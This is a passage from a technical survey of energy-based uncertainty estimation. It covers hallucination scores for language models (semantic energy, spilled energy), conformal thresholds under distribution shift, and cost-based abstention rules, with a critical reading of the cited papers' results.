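where the last term disappears at the token that ends the answer. Each logit thus includes everything that could follow. Suppose two first words have no reward of their own. One has a single continuation, with a reward of 2, and the other has ten, each with a reward of 1. Their logits are 2 and $1+\log 10=3.3$, so the model prefers the second word.

Converting an existing language model into an energy function is easy, since $r=q-V(s_{t+1})$. The other direction requires working backward from every possible ending. *Why Energy-Based Models?* describes the difference as doing the same computation in steps or all at once. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, doing it in steps takes a total of 5 million terms.

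The models therefore differ in how much computation training and sampling require, not in which distributions they can represent. The proof allows $q$ and $r$ to be any functions, but a real network can only approximate them. Blondel and colleagues give error bounds for that case.

The conversion also shows what this energy can add to uncertainty estimation:

$$E(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)-V(x)$$

Ranking answers to the same prompt by energy gives the same order as ranking them by probability. When answers to different prompts are compared, the only information energy adds to probability is $V(x)$, the overall level of the logits at the first position, which training does not determine.

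### Semantic Energy

Semantic entropy is an established way to detect wrong answers. It samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. If all the answers have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that such uniformly wrong answers are common. On CSQA, a Chinese question set, when all of the model Qwen3-8B's answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong 44% of the time.

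Their alternative keeps the groups but scores them by logits. For a group $C$ among $n$ sampled answers, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, the score is

$$U(C)=-\frac1n\sum_{i\in C}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}q\big(s_t^{(i)},y_t^{(i)}\big)$$

A lower score means a more reliable answer. Ma and colleagues tested the score on CSQA and on TriviaQA, a collection of English trivia questions. To compute AUROC and FPR95, they treated wrong answers as unfamiliar inputs and correct answers as familiar ones.

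| Model and questions | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, energy | FPR95, energy | AUROC, energy, if all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 74.6% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 74.7% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 65.0% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 63.7% | 0.658 |

The ranking improved in every case, but about two-thirds to three-quarters of wrong answers still passed the 95% threshold. Semantic entropy, the only baseline, is always zero when all samples agree, so almost any informative score would beat it in those cases, including the average log-probability of the tokens. The experiments therefore don't show that the level of the logits helped.

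Shifting every logit by the same constant can even change how the score ranks answers to a single question. Suppose four of five samples are "Paris", with an average logit of 20, and one is "Lyon", with an average of 18. The scores are −16 and −3.6, and "Paris" ranks first because its score is lower. Subtracting 30 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the scores become 8 and 2.4, so "Lyon" ranks first.

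Ma and colleagues justify using raw logits by imagining a partition function over every token that could occur in the real world, which they assume is the same at every position. That sum includes the model's own vocabulary, so whenever the vocabulary's contribution rises, the contribution from all other tokens would have to fall by the same amount. There is no evidence that it does. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies and resemble them only because of how networks are initialized and regularized.

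### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, need only one answer. They compare the logit of a chosen token with the log-partition one position later:

$$\Delta E_t=V(s_{t+1})-q(s_t,y_t)$$

If one reads the model as a joint density over text, in the way JEM reads a classifier, both quantities describe the same text up to and including $y_t$. Minut and colleagues argue that they should therefore be equal, and they call the difference spilled energy. (The paper prints the definition with opposite signs on its two sides. The formula here follows the first.)

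The laws of probability do not require the spill to be zero. It is the per-token reward of Blondel and colleagues with the sign reversed, and any rewards define a valid distribution over answers. The spill can also be removed without changing the model's behavior. If the chosen token has a logit of 18 and the next log-partition is 21, the spill is 3. Lowering all logits at the next position by 3 makes it zero without changing any probabilities. Repeating this at each position removes all spill before the final token. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that neither the architecture nor the loss forces the two quantities to agree, so any link between spills and errors has to be established by experiment.

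In the first experiment, language models scored correct and incorrect sums of 13-digit numbers. Spilled energy separated the two well, even when the incorrect sums were off by only 1 to 10. But the researchers had inserted the errors, and the models probably gave many of the altered digits low logits, whereas in a real hallucination the model generates the wrong token itself.

The second experiment used the models' own answers on nine benchmarks, covering trivia, mathematics, film reviews and other tasks. The table shows the average AUROC. Marginal energy is the free energy $-V(s_{t+1})$ alone. A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations to recognize errors. Here it was trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

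| Score | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-3 Instruct | Mistral | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (maximum) | 0.569 | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.634 |
| Probe from another benchmark | 0.628 | 0.642 | 0.621 | 0.656 |
| Marginal energy (minimum) | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.711 |
| Spilled energy (minimum) | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.775 |

"Minimum" and "maximum" refer to the lowest and highest values across the answer's tokens, and the choice between them affects the comparison. In the paper's appendix, the minimum logit reached 0.726 on LLaMA-3, better than spilled energy. Probes also did better when trained on labeled examples from the task being tested, and for LLaMA-3 Instruct they then beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks.

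Spilled energy equals the token's negative log-probability plus the change in the log-partition, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. In the example above, if $V(s_t)$ is 18.5, the spill of 3 consists of 0.5 from the first term and 2.5 from the second. Minut and colleagues also do not report the log-probability alone as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the second term contributes to their results.

The method also depends on finding the few tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a long sentence. Otherwise, punctuation and the first words of sentences cause false alarms. Restricting the score to the answer tokens raised the average AUROC of spilled energy by 24%, to 0.733. This implies an AUROC of 0.59 without the restriction, or 0.49 if the 24% means percentage points. For open-ended questions, a second language model locates the answer. With Mistral Instruct, this succeeded in 87% to 94%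 of cases, depending on the benchmark. The evaluation left out the failures, but a deployed alarm would need a rule for handling them.

### Calibrating latent reasoning steps

Some language models reason in vectors instead of words before they answer. In *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) train an energy function $E(c,l)$ that gives low energy to coherent latent steps $l$, given the context $c$. Before the model answers, a few steps of Langevin dynamics, the noisy descent used to train JEM, move each vector toward lower energy. The language model stays frozen. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method improved the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct over earlier forms of step-by-step reasoning and made its answers substantially more consistent. Consistency here is the accuracy of one attempt divided by the share of problems solved in at least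 one of ten attempts. For example, a model that solves 60% of problems at the first attempt and 80% within ten scores 75%.

Although the procedure is called calibration, it does not match probabilities to observed frequencies. A model that solves the same 30% of problems on every attempt has a consistency rate of 100%, so a high rate does not mean that the model is usually right. The method uses energy to improve the reasoning, and the energy after refinement would need a separate test before it could be used as a warning.

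### Energy-based transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, build the energy into the language model itself. The network takes a context $x$ and a candidate prediction $\hat y$, here a distribution over the next token, and outputs one energy. Prediction starts from a random candidate and moves it downhill:

$$\hat y_{i+1}=\hat y_i-\alpha\nabla_{\hat y}E(x,\hat y_i)$$

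Training compares the final candidate with the actual next token and adjusts the network so that the descent ends closer to that token. The model can take more descent steps on a hard token, or start from several random candidates and keep the result with the lowest energy.

On an unfamiliar task with nested brackets, extra steps improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 7.2%. Combining extra steps with choosing among candidates by energy improved it by 18.7%. This is evidence that the energy ranks candidates for the same context usefully.

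Gladstone and colleagues also report that the energy reflects uncertainty. In two example sentences, easy tokens such as "the" and "but" reached low energies, while the energies of "fox" and "problem" stayed higher and did not settle. In a video, the energy was high while the scene was mostly empty, fell when a blue garment appeared and rose again when it left. They write that energy correlates strongly with difficulty, but the main text supports this only with these examples and gives no correlation coefficient, AUROC or calibration error.

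Comparing energies between tokens is also less justified than comparing candidates for one token, because the training loss depends on the energy only through its slope with respect to $\hat y$. Adding 10 to every energy in one context changes neither the predictions nor the loss, but it makes that context look harder than the others. The examples suggest that training happens to produce a sensible ranking across contexts, but they don't show how reliable that ranking is.

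The results show even less about calibration. The model's token distributions are already probabilities, so researchers could test their calibration in the usual way. The largest models had 800 million parameters and struggled with data that have many distinct plausible outcomes, where a planner particularly needs to know the uncertainty.

### Using one threshold for several tasks

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Minut and colleagues set a threshold on one task and measured its errors on another. Minut and colleagues do write that a simple threshold easily separates correct from incorrect answers across their nine benchmarks. Their AUROCs for individual benchmarks contradict this:

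| Model and score (minimum) | Questions with supporting text | Mathematics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 Instruct, marginal energy | 0.976 | 0.706 | 0.144 |
| LLaMA-3 Instruct, spilled energy | 0.930 | 0.656 | 0.477 |
| Mistral Instruct, marginal energy | 0.979 | 0.676 | 0.187 |
| Mistral Instruct, spilled energy | 0.975 | 0.666 | 0.598 |

Marginal energy is almost perfect on the first task and strongly reversed on the third, so a threshold set on the questions would tend to flag correct judgments of film reviews and pass wrong ones. Spilled energy avoids the strong reversal, but it is close to chance on the reviews. For LLaMA-3 Instruct, marginal energy has an AUROC of 0.144 on reviews with the minimum and 0.856 with the maximum. These add up to exactly 1, as the corresponding figures do for the other models, probably because the answers are a single token. The minimum and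 maximum would then be the same number, scored in opposite directions. Using marginal energy therefore requires knowing the right direction for each task in advance.

Further training can also reverse the ranking. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, instruction tuning raised the AUROC of the maximum marginal energy from 0.109 to 0.899 for LLaMA-3 and lowered it from 0.960 to 0.176 for Mistral. *HalluField* (2025) reports higher energy measures for hallucinated answers across three models, but how well these measures separate hallucinated from correct answers varies with the sampling temperature.

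A single threshold may not work across two tasks, even if the score ranks answers perfectly within each. If correct answers score near 2 and wrong ones near 5 on one task, but near 7 and 10 on another, the AUROC is 1 on both, yet a threshold of 3.5 flags every answer on the second. Minut and colleagues note that the size of spilled energy depends on the subject.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) address this problem by using the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. Their score combines the average and maximum entropy of an answer and converts them to positions in a reference distribution, so that scores from different models and tasks share a scale. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it outperformed other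 methods that need only one pass and the logits, and it matched methods that sample many answers. The method has formal error guarantees, but a common scale alone does not ensure the same error rate across models and tasks. A threshold at the 98th percentile of scores for correct answers in the reference data gives a 2% false alarm rate on a new task only if correct answers there exceed it equally often.

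## Conformal thresholds on energies

An out-of-distribution detector needs a threshold as well as a way to rank inputs. Split conformal calibration sets the threshold from the ranks of held-out energies and provably limits false alarms. This guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, so it is not evidence that the detector detects unfamiliar inputs.

The engineer first finishes training the model and chooses the tolerated false alarm rate $\alpha$. The model then scores $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in its training. With these energies sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the one at rank

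$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The alarm flags any new input whose energy is above the threshold. With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest energy. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never goes off, so a 5% rate takes at least 19 calibration inputs and a 1% rate at least 99.

### Why the bound holds

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. The proof needs only exchangeability. If the new input is familiar, its energy and the 99 calibration energies are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Without ties, the new energy is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 energies. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration energy only if its rank is between 96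 and 100, which has probability 5%. In general, the false alarm probability is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$ and falls short of it by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only lower the false alarm probability.

The argument uses nothing but the order of the energies, so neither their units nor the partition function matters.

The calibration inputs have to be separate from the training data because training often lowers the energies of the examples it uses. A threshold set on those examples would be too low and cause too many false alarms. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) use two calibration sets for a similar reason in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*. They train a classifier on artificial outliers placed between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the first set's scores. Because that set influences the training, they use the second to set the final threshold.

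### Errors the bound does not cover

The bound does not limit misses. In the apple-leaf test described earlier, a threshold that accepted 95% of the leaves also accepted 99.6% of the flowers, and conformal calibration would not have changed that. Limiting misses in the same way requires a calibration set of unsafe cases, which some safety filters for planners use. The bound also does not apply to inputs that a planner has picked for their low energy, because they are not exchangeable with randomly drawn ones.

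The false alarm rate can also be low on average but high in a subgroup. If a camera records 90% of its familiar images by day and 10% by night, an alarm that never flags a day image but flags half the night images has a false alarm rate of 5%. A separate threshold for night images would fix this, but setting it for a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 19 familiar night images for calibration.

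The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets, whereas an engineer usually has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the known result that, for continuous scores, the false alarm rate of a single set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. For $n=99$ and $k=95$, its mean is 5% and its standard deviation 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 8%. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that with large calibration sets, the actual error rate exceeds the target about half the time.

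More calibration data narrows the spread of false alarm rates across calibration sets, and a higher threshold makes a high rate less likely. If the engineer sets the threshold at the 98th smallest of the 99 energies instead of the 95th, the false alarm rate is at most 5% for 96% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 2%, but the alarm will probably miss more unfamiliar inputs.

The bound also applies to one input at a time. At 1% per step, a robot that takes 1,000 steps in familiar surroundings will raise about 10 false alarms on average. If the engineer wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in those 1,000 steps, dividing the 5% evenly leaves 0.005% per step, which requires at least 19,999 calibration inputs. If the engineer instead treats each run of 1,000 steps as a single input and scores it by its highest energy, 19 held-out runs are enough, with the threshold set at the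 highest energy in any of them. This also avoids assuming that consecutive frames are exchangeable. They rarely are, because frames from one run resemble each other more than they resemble frames from a new run.

### Conformal p-values

Bates and colleagues express the same calibration as a p-value for each input. With energies, it is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:E(x_i)\ge E(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the count runs over the $n$ calibration inputs. Flagging inputs with $p(x)\le\alpha$ gives the same alarms as the threshold. If four of 99 calibration energies are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.05. A familiar input has at most a 5% chance of a p-value this low. This does not mean that an input with such a p-value has a 5% chance of being familiar.

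P-values are most useful when someone has to review a large batch. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are abnormal and a 5% threshold catches 80 of them. It also flags about 495 normal scans, so 86% of the flagged scans are false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits this share. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $r\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $r$ smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60 and $\alpha=0.1$, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first three inputs.

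The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs at or below $\alpha$. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. The calibration set must also be large enough, because no p-value can be lower than $1/(n+1)$. Flagging 100 of 10,000 scans at $\alpha=0.1$ requires p-values of 0.001 or less, and therefore at least 999 calibration scans.

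The same dependence invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way to check whether a whole batch is familiar. The test adds up $-2\log p$ over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Any two p-values of familiar inputs have a correlation of about $1/n$, but the effect builds up over a large batch. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, and both are large, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate raises false alarms 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71.7%. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected version of the test.

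The p-values can also be adjusted so that, for a chosen share of calibration sets, they are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. An engineer can then choose a threshold after seeing the whole curve of estimated false alarm rates without losing the guarantee.

Karzanov and Detyniecki recommend conformal p-values because energy thresholds tuned on validation data have no formal guarantee. The practical difference can be small, since the 95th percentile of energies in a large validation set of familiar inputs is nearly the conformal threshold. They also acknowledge that limiting false alarms often reduces a detector's power, so it misses some unfamiliar inputs.

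### Prediction sets and raw energies

Conformal calibration can also produce a set of possible labels. The engineer computes a score $S(x_i,y_i)$ for each calibration input with its correct label and takes the score at rank $k$ as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. By the same rank argument, the set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Statisticians call this probability the coverage.

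The guarantee holds if the score is the raw energy $E(x,y)$, but adding a constant to all of an input's energies can change its set without changing its softmax probabilities. Suppose there are two labels, and the set contains those with energies of at most −6. An input with energies of −5 and −1 gets an empty set, although its first label has a softmax probability of 0.98. Subtracting 5 from both energies makes them −10 and −6, and the set then contains both labels.

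Normalizing each input separately removes this effect. Subtracting the input's free energy from $E(x,y)$ gives $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is 0.018 for the second input's first label and 4.018 for its other label. Unlike $\log Z$, the free energy differs between inputs, so subtracting it changes the ranks and therefore the prediction sets. The free energy is also easy to compute because it sums only over the labels.

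An empty set could still be useful as a warning. The second input's free energy is about −5, compared with −10 for the first, so it may be less familiar. But a raw-energy set mixes this signal with uncertainty about the label. Using normalized scores for the set and a separate free-energy threshold for the warning can keep the two apart.

### Rescaling scores by free energy

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, combine the two signals deliberately. They multiply a score based on softmax probabilities by a factor that depends on the free energy $F(x)$:

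$$S'(x,y)=S(x,y)\cdot\frac1\beta\log\left(1+e^{-\beta F(x)}\right)$$

In the experiments $\beta$ is 1, so the factor is close to $-F(x)$ when the free energy is well below zero. One of the rescaled scores is APS (adaptive prediction sets), which sums the probabilities of all labels more probable than $y$, then adds a random fraction of the probability of $y$.

Multiplying the score has the same effect as giving each input its own threshold. Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 4.5 for the rescaled score. The prediction set for an input with a free energy of −10 then contains labels with APS scores up to 0.45. At −5 the limit rises to 0.90, and at −3 it is 1.48, so the set contains every label because APS scores never exceed 1.

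To prove validity, note that the score and the free energy are fixed functions, so applying them to exchangeable pairs of inputs and labels gives exchangeable scores, and the rank argument applies as before. APS includes a random number, but drawing it independently for each input preserves exchangeability. The engineer must use other data to tune settings such as the temperature. The proof uses no property of the free energy, so multiplying the score by the image's average brightness instead would be just as valid. To find out whether the free energy helps, one has to examine the prediction sets.

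The table gives average set sizes. LAC (least ambiguous class) is a simpler score, equal to the negative of the label's probability. Akhavan Attar and colleagues divide this score by the factor because the score is negative.

| Images and target error rate | APS | APS with energy | LAC | LAC with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 3.17 | 3.16 | 2.54 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 25.79 | 22.90 | 21.14 | 20.65 |
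| ImageNet, 10% | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet, 1% | 39.08 | 32.93 | 14.79 | 13.89 |
| Places365, 10% | 7.56 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 6.19 |
| Places365, 1% | 46.81 | 40.73 | 37.12 | 35.28 |

Coverage stayed at the target throughout. At a 1% error rate, the energy factor made APS sets 11% to 16% smaller, but plain LAC sets were even smaller in every row. For ImageNet at 1%, LAC sets had fewer than half as many labels as APS sets with energy. Adding energy to LAC helped only slightly.

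Akhavan Attar and colleagues report ImageNet results at the 1% target that suggest LAC adapts to the difficulty of the input better than plain APS, although they describe LAC as non-adaptive and prefer APS because its sets are meant to grow with difficulty. LAC sets averaged 10.8 labels for images whose correct label the classifier ranked first and 56.2 for those whose correct label it ranked between 51st and 100th. Plain APS sets averaged 39.1 labels for the easiest images and 37.5 for those whose correct label ranked between 11th and 100th. With the energy factor, these averages were 32.3 and 37.8, so the harder images had larger sets.

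The factor did not improve coverage on the hardest images. With a target of 99%, APS sets contained the correct label for only 76% of the images where the classifier ranked that label between 11th and 100th, and for none where it ranked the label lower. These two groups made up 2.6% of the test images and accounted for nearly all the sets that missed the correct label. The grouping exaggerates the problem, since a set of about 38 labels is bound to miss a label ranked below 100th. But it shows that sets can reach 99% coverage overall while always missing the correct label on the images the classifier gets most wrong.

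Akhavan Attar and colleagues state that the coverage guarantee no longer applies to unfamiliar images. At best, the prediction sets grow, which can serve as a warning. They tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on Places365 scenes with a 5% error target. The energy factor increased the average APS set from 14.9 to 93.4 of the 100 labels. For RAPS and SAPS, two variants that penalize low-ranked labels, the averages rose only from 9.0 to 9.1 and from 8.8 to 9.5. The usefulness of set size as a warning therefore depends heavily on the base score, and an ordinary energy-based detector could flag unfamiliar images more directly.

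### Reweighting after a shift

A system's familiar inputs can change after calibration, for example when winter comes or a hospital starts to see older patients. Calibration and new inputs are then no longer exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues repair the bound for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of answers for a given input does not. (An alarm on the input's energy doesn't need the second condition, because it involves no answers.)

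Their method gives each calibration input a weight $w(x_i)$, the density of such inputs after the shift divided by their density before. The weights are scaled to add up to 1 together with the new input's own weight:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

The threshold is the lowest calibration energy at which the inputs with that energy or less have total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the threshold rises if the shift makes difficult inputs more common and falls if it makes them rarer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same weighting to label shift, in which class frequencies change.

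Suppose 80 of 100 calibration images show daytime and 20 show night, and the shift reverses these shares. The weights are then 0.25 for day and 4 for night. Weights of 1 and 16 would give the same threshold because a common factor cancels in the formula, so the density ratio needs to be known only up to a constant. This suits energy-based models. If one model describes the old inputs and another the new ones, $e^{E_{\text{old}}(x)-E_{\text{new}}(x)}$ can serve as the weight without computing either partition function. The energies must still have the right scale, since an error of 1 in the difference changes a weight by a factor of 2.7.

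A more common approach is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new, unlabeled ones. If it gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the input's weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with five input features and a coverage target of 90%. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal intervals covered only 82.2% of outcomes. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated by either of two classifiers raised it to 91.0%. Estimating this ratio is much harder for images than for five features.

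Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set, so the error rate varies more from one calibration set to another. A common estimate of the effective size is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is about 31 for the 100 day and night images. Older bounds on this variation can be too pessimistic because they depend on the largest weight. Pournaderi gives the example of a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the new one, with a weight of about 21. A worst-case bound effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21. For a 5% error target, Pournaderi's bound instead uses the average weight over the 5% of new inputs with the largest weights, which is 5.2.

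Weighting cannot help with entirely new kinds of input. As *KMM-CP* (2026) notes, the method normally assumes that any input that can occur after the shift could also have occurred in the calibration data. Breaking this assumption is dangerous for an alarm because the threshold becomes infinite when an input's own weight is more than a share $\alpha$ of the total. With 99 calibration inputs of weight 1 and $\alpha=0.05$, this happens at any weight above about 5.2. An infinite threshold makes a prediction set include every answer, which is cautious, but it prevents an alarm from going off for the inputs that were rarest in the calibration data.

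The engineer should estimate the weights only from new inputs that someone has accepted as familiar. If the engineer uses everything the system receives, including faults, the method treats the faults as normal. With perfect weights, a 5% alarm then flags at most 5% of all incoming inputs, so if 20% of them come from a broken sensor, it misses at least three-quarters of these.

### Thresholds that keep adapting

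Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the shift and correct the threshold as errors occur. Their method keeps a working error level $\alpha_t$ and updates it after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the correct answer fell outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.005$, an error lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger or leaves it the same. A success raises the level by 0.0005.

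The proof needs no probability theory. If the working level falls below 0, the next set contains every answer, so no error can occur and the level rises again. For a similar reason it can't rise far above 1, so it always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If $N_T$ is the number of errors in the first $T$ steps, adding up the updates gives

$$\left|\frac{N_T}{T}-\alpha\right|\le\frac1T\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

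This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, but it limits only the long-run average error rate. With the settings above and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. The average error rate over 10,000 steps is within 1.8 percentage points of the target, but over 1,000 steps it could be as high as 28%. From the same starting level, the method can make 23 errors in a row before its sets contain every answer. A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the sets fluctuate more.

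Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility. Coverage over two-year windows strayed from 90% by about as much as expected from chance, while a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance.

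The method needs the correct answer after each prediction. A JEPA can meet this condition if the prediction set is a ball around the predicted latent, because the next observation shows whether the actual latent fell inside. An OOD alarm usually can't, because it gets no feedback on which inputs were familiar. Counting every alarm as an error would be a mistake, because if a sensor broke permanently, the threshold would rise until the alarm flagged only about a share $\alpha$ of the faulty inputs.

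Enforcing the long-run average too strictly also has a drawback when the data haven't shifted. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that with a constant step size, the threshold moves after every observation, so the error rate at any given moment keeps fluctuating. Strict enforcement makes some of this fluctuation unavoidable. A perfect threshold with a 5% error rate produces about 500 errors in 10,000 independent steps, with a standard deviation of 22. A method that must stay much closer to 500 has to move away from the perfect threshold to offset chance variation.

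Gui and colleagues prove that limiting how far the average error rate may differ from its target makes the error rate at individual steps less accurate once the allowed difference shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$. If it shrinks no faster than that, one method can satisfy the limit on every data sequence and still track the correct error rate on stable data as well as ordinary split conformal calibration does, up to a constant factor. The method uses the ordinary threshold and overrides it only when the running count of errors would otherwise break the limit.

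## Abstaining on the basis of an energy

A conformal threshold limits how often an alarm flags familiar inputs, but it doesn't determine whether a system should answer a particular input or hand it to a person. That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and on the consequences of errors and handovers.

### Chow's rule

The best policy when these quantities are known goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let $c$ be the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. The system should abstain when

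$$P(\text{error}\mid x)>c$$

If a radiologist's review costs \$20 and a wrong diagnosis costs \$500, $c$ is 4%. When a scan has a 10% chance of error, answering would cost \$50 on average, so the review is cheaper. At a 1% chance of error, answering would cost \$5 on average, which is less than the review.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the limit a probability falls on. With two classes and $c=0.2$, a class probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, since both are above 0.8. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

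Ranking inputs by energy does not determine their error probabilities, which the abstention rule compares with $c$. For example, three inputs with energies of −12, −9 and −6 might have error probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10%, or of 5%, 15% and 40%. Both sets agree with the ranking, but if $c$ is 4%, the rule abstains on one input in the first case and on all three in the second.

### Risk against coverage

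A ranking determines which inputs to abstain on first. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Gradually loosening the threshold for answering traces a curve of risk against coverage.

Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs and gets two wrong, the ones with the seventh-lowest and the highest energy. Answering only the six lowest-energy inputs gives a risk of 0. The risk is 14% at 70% coverage, 11% at 90%, and 20% at 100%. Risk can therefore fall as well as rise as coverage increases, which complicates some of the guarantees below.

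A hospital that can review 30% of its scans needs only a ranking to choose them, but it needs labeled data to find out how many errors remain among the other 70%. That number depends heavily on the quality of the ranking. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, Geifman and El-Yaniv found an error rate of 10% when they ranked photographs by softmax confidence, and over 20% when they ranked them by how much the output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off.

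### From energy to error probability

To apply Chow's rule, an engineer can run the model on labeled inputs, record each energy and whether the answer was wrong, and fit a map from one to the other. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$P(\text{error}\mid E)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(aE+b)}}$$

With $a=0.8$ and $b=4$, the error probability is 1.8% at an energy of −10, 8.3% at −8 and 50% at −5. It reaches 4% at about −9, so the hospital's system should abstain above that energy.

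Isotonic regression assumes only that the error probability never falls as the energy rises, not that it follows an S-shaped curve. If four equally large groups of inputs, ordered from lowest to highest energy, have error rates of 1%, 6%, 4% and 15%, isotonic regression merges the middle two and assigns both 5%. Because it is more flexible, it usually needs more data than fitting an S-shaped curve.

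Either map gives the average error rate among inputs with a given energy. But an input whose label is a pure guess can have almost the same energy as one whose label is nearly certain, as the earlier example with ten logits showed, and the map then gives both almost the same error rate.

Adding more scores to the map may not help. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) fitted such a curve to the softmax confidence and entropy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the curve ranked errors above correct answers with an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the distance from an image's features to the center of its predicted class lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The fitting set had 1,000 images but only 76 errors, and the fit maximizes the likelihood of the labels rather than the quality of the ranking. The experiment covers one network trained with one random seed.

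The map stops being valid when the relation between energy and error changes. Retraining can change the scale of the energies, so that the old parameters no longer apply. New kinds of input cause a subtler failure. Suppose the model mislabels 8.3% of familiar inputs with energies near −8. If unfamiliar inputs, for which every available label is wrong, come to make up 10% of the inputs at that energy, the true error rate there rises to about 17.5%, but the map still gives 8.3%.

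Extrapolating the map beyond the range of energies used to fit it is even more dangerous. An input far from the training data can push a ReLU classifier's energy well below any in the labeled set. At an energy of −30, the curve above gives an error probability of two in a billion. The classifier should therefore also abstain when the energy is below the fitted range.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed risk

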